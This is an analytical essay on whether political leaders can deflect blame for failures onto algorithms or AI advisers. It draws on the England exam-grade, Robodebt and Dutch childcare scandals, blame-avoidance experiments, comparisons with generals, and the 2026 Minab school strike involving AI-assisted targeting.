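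Morrison argued that a minister was entitled to assume that officials would advise him properly, including on whether a scheme was lawful. He did not blame the computer, but a leader who had followed an AI recommendation would probably offer a similar excuse. The commission rejected Morrison's argument because officials had told him in writing that the law would need to change. Written advice can protect a leader, but any warning in it is also evidence that the leader was warned.

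Morrison rejected the findings. The commission also referred him to the National Anti-Corruption Commission for investigation, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, although a referral is not a finding of guilt. By then his party had been out of government for a year, so he had no ministerial post to lose. He had become prime minister in 2018 and won an election in 2019, while the scheme was still running. Osborne and Ikonomou's *Ministers taken to task for unlawful robodebt scheme* reported that taxpayers paid A$2.55 million towards the legal costs of the former prime ministers and ministers who gave evidence. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had breached their code of conduct, which does not apply to ministers.

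### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the national data protection authority later ruled that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

The model only selected people for checking, and some victims came under suspicion in other ways, such as by using a childcare agency that officials were investigating. Much of the harm came from an all-or-nothing rule, under which officials demanded the whole benefit back for a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of the childcare fee. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The tax authority adopted this strict reading of the law, ministers let it continue, and the highest administrative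 court upheld it until 2019.

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts. Warnings had been available for years. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families, and a legal adviser inside the tax authority wrote that it should compensate them, but senior officials did not act on the advice. Several politicians told the committee that the authority had not given them the information they needed. They were blaming officials, and they made little use of the risk model in their defence.

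In this case ministers lost more than officials did. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. In January 2021 Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, stepped down as leader of the Labour Party, and the whole cabinet resigned the next day. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, said his government had to take collective responsibility. Prosecutors decided not to charge anyone at the tax authority. In March 2021 Rutte's party came first in the election, and he later formed another government. Voters may have rewarded him for accepting responsibility, but his handling of the pandemic could explain the result just as well.

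| Case | Blame politicians put on the algorithm | Blame politicians put on officials | Cost to ministers | Cost to officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades | Johnson called it a "mutant" | Williamson said Ofqual had assured him it was fair | Williamson kept his job for another year | The heads of Ofqual and the department left within three weeks of results day |
| Robodebt | Little | Morrison said he had relied on officials | Damning findings, after they had lost power | Misconduct findings against 12 people |
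| Dutch childcare benefits | Little | Ministers said the tax authority had not informed them | The cabinet resigned, but Rutte returned as prime minister | No prosecutions |

Only Johnson emphasized the algorithm, so only one of the three scandals really tests that excuse. The scandals also differ from a leader taking advice from an AI, because the ministers approved systems that officials then applied to thousands of people, and the ministers did not receive a recommendation about each person. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) observes that people who use such systems at work usually remain responsible for the decisions but have no say in whether to adopt the system. A war leader might both approve an AI adviser and make the decisions it advises on, and so have fewer people to blame.

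An AI adviser might still make a better excuse than these algorithms did. Inquiries could trace the failures of the exam algorithm and Robodebt to people's decisions to hold grades down and to average incomes. If an AI adviser mistook a military exercise for preparations to attack, the mistake would not be something anyone had decided it should do.

### Do excuses work?

The political psychologist Kathleen McGraw studied how politicians explain unpopular decisions in two papers, *Avoiding Blame* (1990) and *Managing Blame* (1991). She distinguished excuses from justifications. In an excuse, the politician admits that something bad happened but denies full responsibility, for example by saying that colleagues made the decision or that nobody could have foreseen the result. In a justification, the politician accepts responsibility but argues that the decision was right, or less harmful than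 it looks.

McGraw asked people to judge fictional legislators who gave different explanations for the same decision. People were generally more satisfied with justifications, in which legislators appealed to a principle such as fairness, than with excuses, in which they spread the responsibility or pleaded ignorance. Johnson offered an excuse when he blamed a "mutant algorithm", and a justification when he argued in 2025 that the government had been trying to protect the value of everyone's grades.

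A leader could use an AI recommendation as an excuse ("The system misled me") or as a justification ("I acted on the best evidence available"). McGraw's results suggest that the justification would work better, but the leader would then have to defend the decision to trust the system. That would be difficult for someone who had privately thought the recommendation was wrong.

Miller and Reeves similarly found in experiments that executives kept more support by accepting blame than by deflecting it. The result held for both invented scenarios and real crises, so it is less likely to depend on one unusual story. But neither they nor McGraw tested what happens when a politician blames a machine. Their results also concern public opinion, whereas an official inquiry may care more about documents than about how well a leader apologises. A leader who might face a court also has a reason not to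 admit fault, even if an apology would please voters.

### Whom politicians hold responsible

Politicians may blame officials because they honestly think the officials were responsible. *The politics of distributing blame and credit* (Schönhage, Bækgaard and Geys, 2024) examined this among 1,073 local politicians in Norway, where local councils run the primary schools. Some politicians read that their schools had done better than those in similar neighbouring areas, and others read that theirs had done worse. Each then chose one or more explanations from a list as the most important.

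Overall, 86% of the elected politicians named school staff, 61% named parents, 44% named regional or national government, 37% named the politicians who governed the area, and 23% named the local opposition. They named staff even more often when the results were good, so they were at least as ready to credit staff as to blame them. When the results were poor, members of the governing coalition were also more likely than their opponents to name the coalition itself.

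Party loyalty did influence how politicians saw the national government. When their party was out of power nationally, the odds that politicians held higher levels of government responsible were about 1.4 times higher for poor results than for good ones. When their party was in power nationally, the odds were about 1.5 times higher for good results than for poor ones.

Schönhage and colleagues also reminded half of the politicians that school results matter to voters. The reminder had no clear effect on how much they shifted blame, which counts modestly against the theory that politicians shift blame because they fear losing votes. The politicians probably already knew that voters care about schools, and their anonymous survey answers could not lose them any votes. Norwegian local politics also depends on compromise between parties, so politicians may attack each other less there than in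 Britain or the United States.

The survey did not include an algorithm among the possible explanations. But it suggests that politicians mostly blame whoever they think had control over the result, and apart from that prefer to blame a rival party. A leader could accuse political rivals of choosing a bad AI system if the rivals had bought it, but not if the leader's own government had introduced it.

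### Blaming AI in 2025 and 2026

Clear cases of an elected leader blaming an AI system for a bad decision seem to be rare, leaving aside the argument over AI's part in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The nearest well-known example is a different kind of excuse. In September 2025, when reporters asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing objects out of a White House window, he suggested that AI had generated it, although his staff had already indicated that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

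Trump was denying that the event had happened, whereas a leader who blames an AI adviser admits the failure but denies being at fault. The remark shows that a president has thought of AI as something to blame, though he may have been joking. It doesn't show whether he would follow an AI's advice to gain an excuse.

A British police chief blamed an AI system for an error in official advice. West Midlands Police had supported banning fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. Its intelligence report referred to an earlier match that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force did not use AI. In January 2026, he wrote to them that the error had come from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

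Guildford was not an elected politician, and he was also in trouble for misinforming MPs and for other errors in the report. Still, the case suggests that blaming AI is a poor excuse when somebody could easily have checked its output. The excuse might work better for a leader who relied on an AI's secret military assessment, which is harder for outsiders to check.

### Failures that never became scandals

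The three main cases are a biased sample, since people know about them only because they became scandals. If governments blamed an algorithm for 100 failures, and in 70 of them the public accepted the explanation and lost interest, inquiries would mainly investigate the other 30. Anyone who studied those inquiries would conclude that the excuse hardly ever works. The cases show that blaming an algorithm does not reliably protect politicians, but they can't show how often doing so works.

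Governments might also use algorithms to keep a decision from becoming controversial. The Conversation's analysis of the exams dispute, *Gavin Williamson, Ofqual and the great A-level blame game*, argues that governments like algorithms partly because they make difficult political choices look technical. There is no good evidence that Williamson chose calculated grades for this reason, since he had an obvious policy reason to prevent a sudden rise in grades.

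Researchers could get a fairer sample by starting with errors instead of scandals. National auditors, courts and ombudsmen regularly find mistakes in government decisions, some made with algorithms and some without. A study could take several hundred mistakes that harmed similar numbers of people, then compare how often ministers faced calls to resign, and how often they did resign, with and without an algorithm involved. Lower rates in the algorithm cases would be much better evidence that algorithms shield ministers from blame than a collection of famous scandals. The study would still miss errors that nobody found, which may be common in secret military work.

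## Would an AI adviser protect a leader from blame better than a general does?

Leaders who want political cover for a military decision usually look to their generals, whom much of the public trusts more than it trusts politicians. After a failed operation, a respected general would probably protect a leader from blame better than an AI adviser would. But overruling an AI might be less politically dangerous, because it cannot take its objections to the press.

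### What a general's support is worth

For *Listening to the Generals*, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013) surveyed 5,500 American adults in the summer of 2012 about using force abroad, and told some of them what senior officers thought. Opposition from the officers cut public support by 7 percentage points, while their endorsement added 3, according to *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), a summary by CNAS, the think tank that published the study. A leader would therefore lose more public support by defying the generals than they would gain by agreeing with them.

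These figures measure support for an operation that has not happened yet. They don't show whether people would blame a leader less for a failed war if the generals had backed it, or more for refusing a war the generals wanted.

Many Americans say a president should follow the generals' advice. In one survey cited in *Bargaining with the Military* (Payne, 2023), 83% thought a president at war should basically do so, up from 67% in 1998. In another, from 2019, more than 45% thought the president should do so even when he disagreed. War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, reports that about 30% of both Republicans and Democrats in the late 1990s strongly agreed that civilians should have the final say on using force. By 2021, 15% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats did.

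These answers partly reflect party loyalty. Payne notes that people are more willing to let a president overrule the generals when the president belongs to their own party. *Personal Values or a Democratic Value?* (Kato, Oshida and colleagues, 2026) found a similar political divide in Japan. Its 901 respondents read about a prime minister who ordered Japanese troops on a support mission in Africa to continue after an attack on their base. In some versions the commander obeyed, and in others he judged the risk too high and stopped. When he disobeyed, right-wing respondents trusted the military less, but left-wing respondents trusted it more. Disobedience also lowered trust in the prime minister, especially among moderate and right-wing respondents. A general who resists can therefore hurt a leader even among voters who liked the order.

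There is less evidence about blame after a failure. Maxey writes in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (2025) that military advice can reduce the blame people put on civilian leaders, but also cites the political scientist Peter Feaver's view that the American public held civilians, not the military, accountable for Afghanistan and Iraq. Margulies and Blankshain similarly suggest in *Specific Sources of Trust in Generals* (2022) that people may blame failures on civilian policymakers, whereas after Vietnam they blamed the military. Military advice could reduce a leader's blame even if the public mostly blames civilians. A president who took most of the blame for Iraq might have taken even more if the generals had publicly opposed the war.

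Handing the fighting to somebody else doesn't seem to protect leaders from blame much either. In an experiment reported in *Can Hierarchy Dodge Bullets?* (Johnson, Geva and Meier, 2019), people read about a failed mission to protect an American diplomat, carried out by either soldiers or private contractors. Using contractors could make the performance look worse and perhaps increased the blame, because people saw them as an inferior substitute. If voters see an AI adviser as an inferior substitute for a general, they might also blame the leader for choosing it.

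Presidents nevertheless behave as if generals protect them. Maxey and Michael Kenwick found that presidents were more likely to mention military advisers in gloomy speeches about Afghanistan and Iraq, such as those that anticipated casualties. In a 1996 election debate, a questioner asked President Clinton whether he bore some responsibility for rising drug use among teenagers. Clinton replied that he had appointed a four-star general as the country's "drug czar".

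President Trump's handling of Afghanistan is the closest of these precedents to deference. In 2017 he let the defence secretary, James Mattis, a retired general, set troop numbers there, a decision that presidents had always made themselves. Trump had criticised the war for years, and in his speech announcing the new strategy that August, he said it went against his instincts. Beliakova (2021), in *Erosion by Deference*, argues that he was probably trying to avoid responsibility for a policy that could lose him support. But he may also have found the generals' arguments convincing, and we can't tell from the speech which motive was stronger.

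### Kennedy and Trump

Two presidents could have made almost the same excuses after a failed operation, but only one did so in public. In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and his forces defeated them within three days. The CIA had begun planning the invasion under the previous president, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, had reviewed it. John F. Kennedy could have blamed any of them. Instead, he told reporters that victory has a hundred fathers and defeat is an orphan, and called himself "the responsible officer of the Government". His approval rating in Gallup's polls rose from 78% shortly before the invasion to 83% shortly after.

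On 29 January 2017, nine days after Trump took office, an American raid in Yemen went wrong. A Navy SEAL, Ryan Owens, and several civilians died. Planning had begun under the previous president. On 28 February, Trump told *Fox & Friends* that the mission had started before he arrived and that the generals had wanted to do it. "And they lost Ryan," he said. An angry CNAS commentary published that day, *Trump just blamed the military for the botched Yemen raid* (2017), contrasted him with President Truman, whose desk sign read "The buck stops here".

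Trump had used the military as an excuse that morning, but that evening he used it to justify the raid, quoting Mattis to Congress as saying that it had been highly successful. Owens's widow received a long ovation during the speech. Gallup put Trump's approval in the low 40s before and after the interview, so it had no obvious effect on his popularity.

The contrast fits the experiments in which executives kept more support by accepting blame, but it doesn't prove much, because voters often rally to a president in a foreign crisis, and Kennedy was popular and new to the job. He also shifted some of the consequences to others. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, and Richard Bissell, who had run the operation, both left the agency within a year. Kennedy's advisers still protected him to some extent, because he could replace them.

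### Expertise

Generals get much of their authority from the military. During the Iraq War, according to Payne, an average of 76% of Americans had high confidence in the military, compared with 40% for the presidency. *Armies and Influence* (Jost and Kertzer 2023) reports two experiments in which Americans were especially likely to defer to people with experience in trusted institutions, even on questions outside those institutions' main work. An AI adviser has no career in a trusted institution. It could earn trust by correctly predicting hundreds of troop movements, but that record would be little help in judging its advice to start a war.

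Generals' popularity is also limited. In a YouGov poll during Trump's second term, 48% of Americans approved of how generals and admirals did their jobs, and 23% disapproved. In the civilian experiments by Ozer and colleagues and by Leib and colleagues, a human adviser gave no more protection from blame than a machine did. If the same is true in war, a general's advantage is smaller than polls about trust suggest.

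Still, a general may be able to lend a mission legitimacy that software can't. In experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, found that officers' views influenced the public mainly by changing how legitimate a mission seemed, and less by changing whether people expected it to succeed. An AI adviser might persuade voters that a raid had a good chance of working, but it is harder to see how it could persuade them that the raid was right. People may feel that an officer who has led soldiers has earned a say in when to risk their lives.

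### Independence

Advice gives a leader little cover if people think the leader arranged it in advance, as the case of President Bush's Social Security commission suggests. An AI system belongs to no party and can't be promoted, so it might look more impartial than a general. American voters increasingly see senior officers as partisan, partly because more retired generals now endorse candidates.

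Presidents can also choose generals who agree with them, which Payne calls stacking the deck. Many senior officers had doubts about George W. Bush's plan to send more troops to Iraq. In January 2007 he announced it anyway, with a new commander, General David Petraeus. That April Bush told Democrats in Congress that Americans had not voted for politicians to replace the commanders' judgment with their own.

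An AI adviser gives a government even more ways to do this. Officials choose the system, write its instructions and decide what information it receives. They can also ask the same question several times and show the cabinet only the answer they prefer. If a system recommends a strike in 30% of runs on the same evidence, and the runs are independent, an official who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one recommendation to strike. People would be more likely to notice a general who kept changing their recommendation.

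A general can also refuse to help. In 2007 the Bush administration wanted a prominent officer to coordinate its policy on Iraq and Afghanistan, and three four-star generals turned the job down, according to Beliakova. Because generals can refuse, the public learns something when one agrees. Some AI systems also refuse certain requests, but a government could buy one that doesn't.

A government could make an AI adviser look more independent by letting someone else control it. If an all-party committee chose the system and its instructions, a leader could defend following its advice by pointing to the committee's choice, much as Kentucky's judges could point to a cut-off that the legislature had set. But leaders would find it harder to get convenient advice from such a system, so many might prefer one they control, even though its advice would protect them less from blame.

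### Contradicting the leader in public

Generals who disagree with a president can give interviews, leak documents or explain their doubts when Congress asks. In 2003, before the Iraq war, General Eric Shinseki told a Senate committee of his concerns about troop levels. The war later went badly, and critics of the Bush administration could quote him. Payne argues that even a general who says nothing improper can hurt a president if the disagreement becomes public.

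An AI adviser cannot start a public dispute with a leader by itself. If a prime minister rejects its recommendation in a private meeting and everyone present keeps quiet, voters may never find out. Overriding it should then bring less blame than overruling a general who might resign the next day. This is a reason to expect leaders to defer less to an AI than to a general, even if they find both equally convincing.

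However, a general's freedom to object also makes their support more valuable. People can suppose that a general who publicly defends a president's operation would have objected if it were foolish, but they can't infer the same from an AI system's silence.

An AI also can't testify in its own defence if the leader exaggerates how firmly it recommended a disastrous strike, but the company that made it can testify. The company's engineers might tell an inquiry that the ministry used an outdated version or ignored a warning about the system's limits. A company that hopes for more defence contracts has a reason to stay quiet, though it may speak up if the accusation threatens its other customers' trust.

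### Punishing the adviser

In March 2017 General Joseph Votel, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, told a Senate committee that he accepted responsibility for the Yemen raid. A general can take the blame for a leader, and can also lose their job. An AI system could produce a sentence accepting responsibility, but hardly anyone would think that settled the matter.

A government can switch off a system or cancel the contract, but that may not satisfy people who want to see someone punished for a disaster. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, delegating an unfair choice to a die reduced the delegator's punishment much less than delegating it to a person did. A leader who blames a machine might likewise face more public anger than one who dismisses a general. The leader could instead dismiss the official in charge of the system, but that official may have had little say in the decision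 to go to war.

One advantage of blaming a machine is that few people would feel sorry for it. Generals have colleagues, veterans and much of the public on their side. A leader who accuses a general of incompetence can look disloyal, especially when soldiers have just died carrying out the leader's order. Blaming generals may also reduce the prestige that made their support worth having. Another article in War on the Rocks, about an experiment on Trump's deployment of troops to the Mexican border, warns that presidents who use the military's standing to promote partisan policies put that standing at risk. An AI adviser could lose its standing too. If a leader blames it for one failed operation, the next operation it recommends will look reckless.

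### The record of the advice

The Joint Chiefs' advice on the Bay of Pigs shows how vague a military record can be. They wrote that an early version of the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for the assessment later said this meant odds of only about 30%, but the report did not give that number. Such vague wording lets a leader claim that the experts were optimistic, while the experts can reply that they never promised success.

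An AI adviser could leave a far more exact record than a general, including the question, the evidence it received, its answer and the time. After a failed raid, the leader could cite the record in their defence if the system had estimated a 75% chance of success, but opponents could use it against them if the estimate was 30%. An inquiry could also ask whether the leader read the warnings attached to the recommendation, as inquiries did with the warnings about Robodebt and England's exam grades.

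Investigators may be able to rerun an AI adviser by entering the original evidence into the same version, whereas a general asked the same question again would answer with hindsight. They could also test whether the recommendation changes when they leave out a doubtful intelligence report or add a fact that the minister had withheld. If the system recommends the strike every time, the leader has a stronger excuse than any general's word could provide. But if it does so only when the question describes the enemy as "preparing to attack", the leader will have to explain who wrote the question.

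How well an AI adviser protects a leader from blame, compared with a general, depends on what the government keeps. Officials can delete logs, and a company may retire an old version of its model within a year or two. A leader who expects to need protection from blame has a reason to save the records, but one who regularly overrides the system has a reason not to.

### When the advice is secret

Voters cannot excuse a leader for following advice they don't know about. Military advice is often secret, but a general can still appear in public and say they support an operation. An AI recommendation is harder to publish safely. Publishing it could reveal the intelligence behind it, and could help a foreign army learn how the system recognises preparations for an attack and how to hide them.

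But leaders can often decide which secrets to release, which changes the incentive to defer. Suppose, in the simple model with L = 5, that a failure brings blame of 2 if the public knows the leader followed the AI, 10 if it knows the leader overrode it, and 6 if it knows of no advice. A leader could release the advice after following it and keep it secret after overriding it.

| What the public learns after a failure | Blame after following | Blame after overriding | The leader follows when p is above |
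|---|---|---|---|
| The advice, always | 2 | 10 | 7/22, about 0.32 |
| The advice if the leader followed it; a 50% chance of a leak otherwise | 2 | 8 | 7/20, or 0.35 |
| The advice only if the leader followed it | 2 | 6 | 7/18, about 0.39 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |

A leader who controls whether the advice stays secret is therefore under less pressure to defer to it, but some pressure remains as long as the leader can use the advice as an excuse. Only complete and lasting secrecy brings the threshold back to 0.5. In practice, a leader who publishes one helpful recommendation will face demands to publish the others, and refusing may look like an admission.

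A leader may also want protection from people with access to the secrets. A prime minister who orders a covert raid might have to defend it to the cabinet, a parliamentary intelligence committee or allied governments. An AI recommendation may protect the leader better in private than in public, since ministers who saw the assessment and raised no objection will find it awkward to complain later. But they might also be harder to impress, because they know who configured the system and what the generals said about it.

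Secret records also sometimes become public. In 2016 Britain's Iraq Inquiry published private notes that Tony Blair sent to President Bush before the 2003 invasion. Blair had left office nine years earlier, so the notes could no longer hurt him in an election, but they affected how people judged his decision. A leader who cares about how history will judge them has to expect that somebody will eventually read the AI's logs too.

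## Who is blamed when military AI contributes to a failure?

In experiments, people blame soldiers less for civilian deaths when a machine did more of the work. That may help a drone operator, but perhaps not the president who sent the drone. The best-documented real case so far is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, in which AI-supported targeting software played a part. No political leader appears to have used the software as an excuse. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and those who raised the role of AI were mainly critics, journalists and unnamed officials.

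### Soldiers who hand the work to a machine

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. The experiments varied how much control a human or a machine had, and measured how much respondents blamed a drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians. Respondents blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous. They considered autonomous systems about as reliable as human-controlled ones, but had less interpersonal trust in them.

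Kennedy and Ozer had also worked on the experiment about the judge and the drunk driver, in which an algorithm's advice did not reduce blame. The most likely reason for the difference is that the judge still made the decision, while the operator of an autonomous drone mostly does not. A president who receives advice from an AI is in the judge's position. The president, or someone who answers to the president, also had a say in whether to use the machine, which the drone operator did not.

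Blame that the soldier escapes may fall on somebody else. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared harm by human soldiers with identical harm by robot soldiers. People blamed the human soldiers more than soldiers who had handed their duties to a robot, and they redirected blame towards others as the humans became less involved. If those others include commanders and ministers, automation could shift blame from soldiers to their leaders.

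Some of the blame may go to the machine. Research led by Rael Dawtry at the University of Essex, described in *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), found that people held a military robot more responsible for the same deaths when it was described as more advanced. A government that praises its systems as highly intelligent might therefore make them easier to blame later.

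The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite outcome, in which the human gets too much of the blame. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in an automated system who takes the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve each of several hundred targets could end up in this position, because the officer's name is on every approval.

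Elish's idea and the finding that people blame operators less as machines take over can both be right. Suppose an operator who flies a drone by hand has 80% of the control over what it hits and gets 80% of the blame. With an autonomous drone, the operator might have 5% of the control and get 40% of the blame. The operator's blame has halved, but it is now eight times what their control would justify.

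Survey experiments also leave out the people who would benefit from making the operator a crumple zone. After a real accident, a manufacturer, a general and a minister may all prefer to blame the operator, and they have far better access to the press than the operator does.

### What people want from military AI

Polls about military AI mostly ask which uses people support. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 American adults taken three days before the Minab strike. Some 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and the same share of Republicans. Three-quarters thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Only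 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them.

People object less to military AI when a human makes the decision. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). They asked how appropriate it would be to use AI for six military tasks, which differed in how much the AI did by itself and whether it was involved in killing.

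| | AI supports a decision | AI proposes an action to a human | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units |

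Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the AI did more by itself. A system that kills without human intervention had the least support in every country. People who thought AI would benefit society and people with hawkish views on foreign policy were much more favourable to military AI in general. Moral opposition to autonomous killing reduced support mainly for the fully autonomous weapon. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that the public accepts military AI under some conditions.

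Neither survey included a question about fault, and knowing that people support a use of AI is not enough to predict whom they will blame when it fails. Someone who approves of AI that identifies targets might be furious with a government whose AI picked a school, because they had expected the government to use it carefully. An opponent of all such systems might blame the leader who bought one and hardly think about the officer who used it.

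The surveys suggest that "the AI decided" would be a dangerous excuse. About four in five Americans want a human to make the final decision, so a leader who says a machine made it admits to doing something most voters oppose. Insisting that a human decided avoids that charge but makes it much harder to blame the AI.

### The first explanations for the strike on Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

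Counts of the dead differ. Iran's authorities reported 168 deaths, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 children. In November, O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gave 156, including 120 children.

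Trump initially suggested that Iran had hit the school. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common kind of human error. Trump responded to such reports by saying he did not know, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Pentagon Review Points to U.S. Misfire in Iran School Strike*.

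The Pentagon opened a formal investigation around the same time. Meanwhile, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the war, was publicly praising AI. He said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped American leaders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react. Cooper was talking about the whole campaign and did not mention the school.

More than 120 Democratic members of Congress then wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack on the school as a war crime. One of them, Sara Jacobs, said that if the United States was responsible, the administration must accept responsibility immediately, and she criticised Trump for blaming Iran without evidence. Asking about AI evidently did not make her less willing to blame the president.

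Albergotti reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (18 March 2026) that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed the human analysts who built the target lists. The compound had probably been on a list that Central Command compiled over decades. Analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images, or had not added public information about the school to the targeting database. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

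In the first three weeks, critics suspected the AI and people close to the military defended it. One would expect the opposite if officials were eager to blame the AI. Albergotti's sources may have been right about the old target list, but they could not rule out that the software contributed later, and some may have wanted to protect a programme they believed in.

### An investigation nobody outside could read

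The Pentagon assigned its investigation to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers said the general had submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. According to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, he also denied American involvement in 38 other reported strikes on Iranian schools and health facilities, but he left Minab out of that denial, which came close to an admission.

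AP (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration had still not directly accepted blame or published any findings. A few days later, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. Officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

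In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for the report's publication date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the report had been almost finished for months, and Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would stay unpublished until at least 3 November. The findings were still secret on 26 November, after the elections.

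If the reports of a deliberate delay are right, the delay is a form of blame avoidance that Weaver called limiting the agenda. The delay also makes AI's role hard to judge, because almost everything known about the investigation comes from unnamed people who chose what to tell reporters.

### Did the Pentagon blame AI?

In September, Bloomberg published the fullest account of the internal review so far, based on information from officials who had taken part in it. The commentator Erfan (2026) summarized the article under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. But the Pentagon had declined to discuss its findings, and only one of the three failures described in Erfan's summary involved AI.

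The first was outdated intelligence. American databases still listed the site as military, although a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main intelligence database.

The second was a shortage of staff to protect civilians. Hegseth had ordered cuts that removed about 90% of the Pentagon's staff for this work. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the school before the strike. In March, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) had already described how the administration ended the civilian-protection programme in 2025.

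The third was too much reliance on AI under time pressure. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest targets. It cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the school's site as a target for the first day, and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Some also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

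The three failures made one another worse. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command's one remaining specialist would have needed about 167 hours, almost seven full days, to spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Faster software was useful because the government wanted so many strikes so quickly, but the software also left fewer chances for somebody to notice the playground.

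It is uncertain how much difference Maven made. A slower process might have caught the mistake, but it would have started with the same wrong database entry. American forces made a similar mistake in 1999, long before such software existed, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after relying on outdated information about its location. President Clinton apologised, and the CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

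The two accounts of the warnings may also conflict. CNN's sources said that officials ignored alerts, whereas Bloomberg's said that staff wrongly expected Maven to alert them. Both could be true if the alerts concerned only the age of the intelligence and staff expected the software to detect errors in it. The difference affects who deserves blame, because an officer who ignored a clear alert could have prevented the strike, while one who trusted a system that gave no alert had much less reason to suspect a mistake.

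If the second description fits the junior staff, they may be in a moral crumple zone. They had little time, bad data and almost no specialist help, because people above them had set the pace and cut the staff. By late November, no public finding had named any of them. However, the unnamed sources who blamed "humans" in March pointed to analysts and reviewers rather than to the politicians who had set staffing levels.

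Even blaming a failure on too much reliance on AI partly blames people, because it implies that somebody should have checked Maven's recommendations. It also raises the question of why nobody had time to check them, which could lead back to Hegseth, who had promised an "AI-first" strategy in January.

### Why the administration did not use the excuse

Trump and Hegseth could have said that a computer had chosen the target, that everyone had believed it was reliable, and that they were as shocked as anyone. Millions of people might have accepted that excuse. There are several plausible reasons why Trump and Hegseth did not use it.

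A government cannot blame a machine for a strike it has not admitted carrying out. Trump first blamed Iran, and months later the administration had still not directly accepted American responsibility. While the investigation was unpublished, saying nothing may have been safer than any explanation, particularly before an election.

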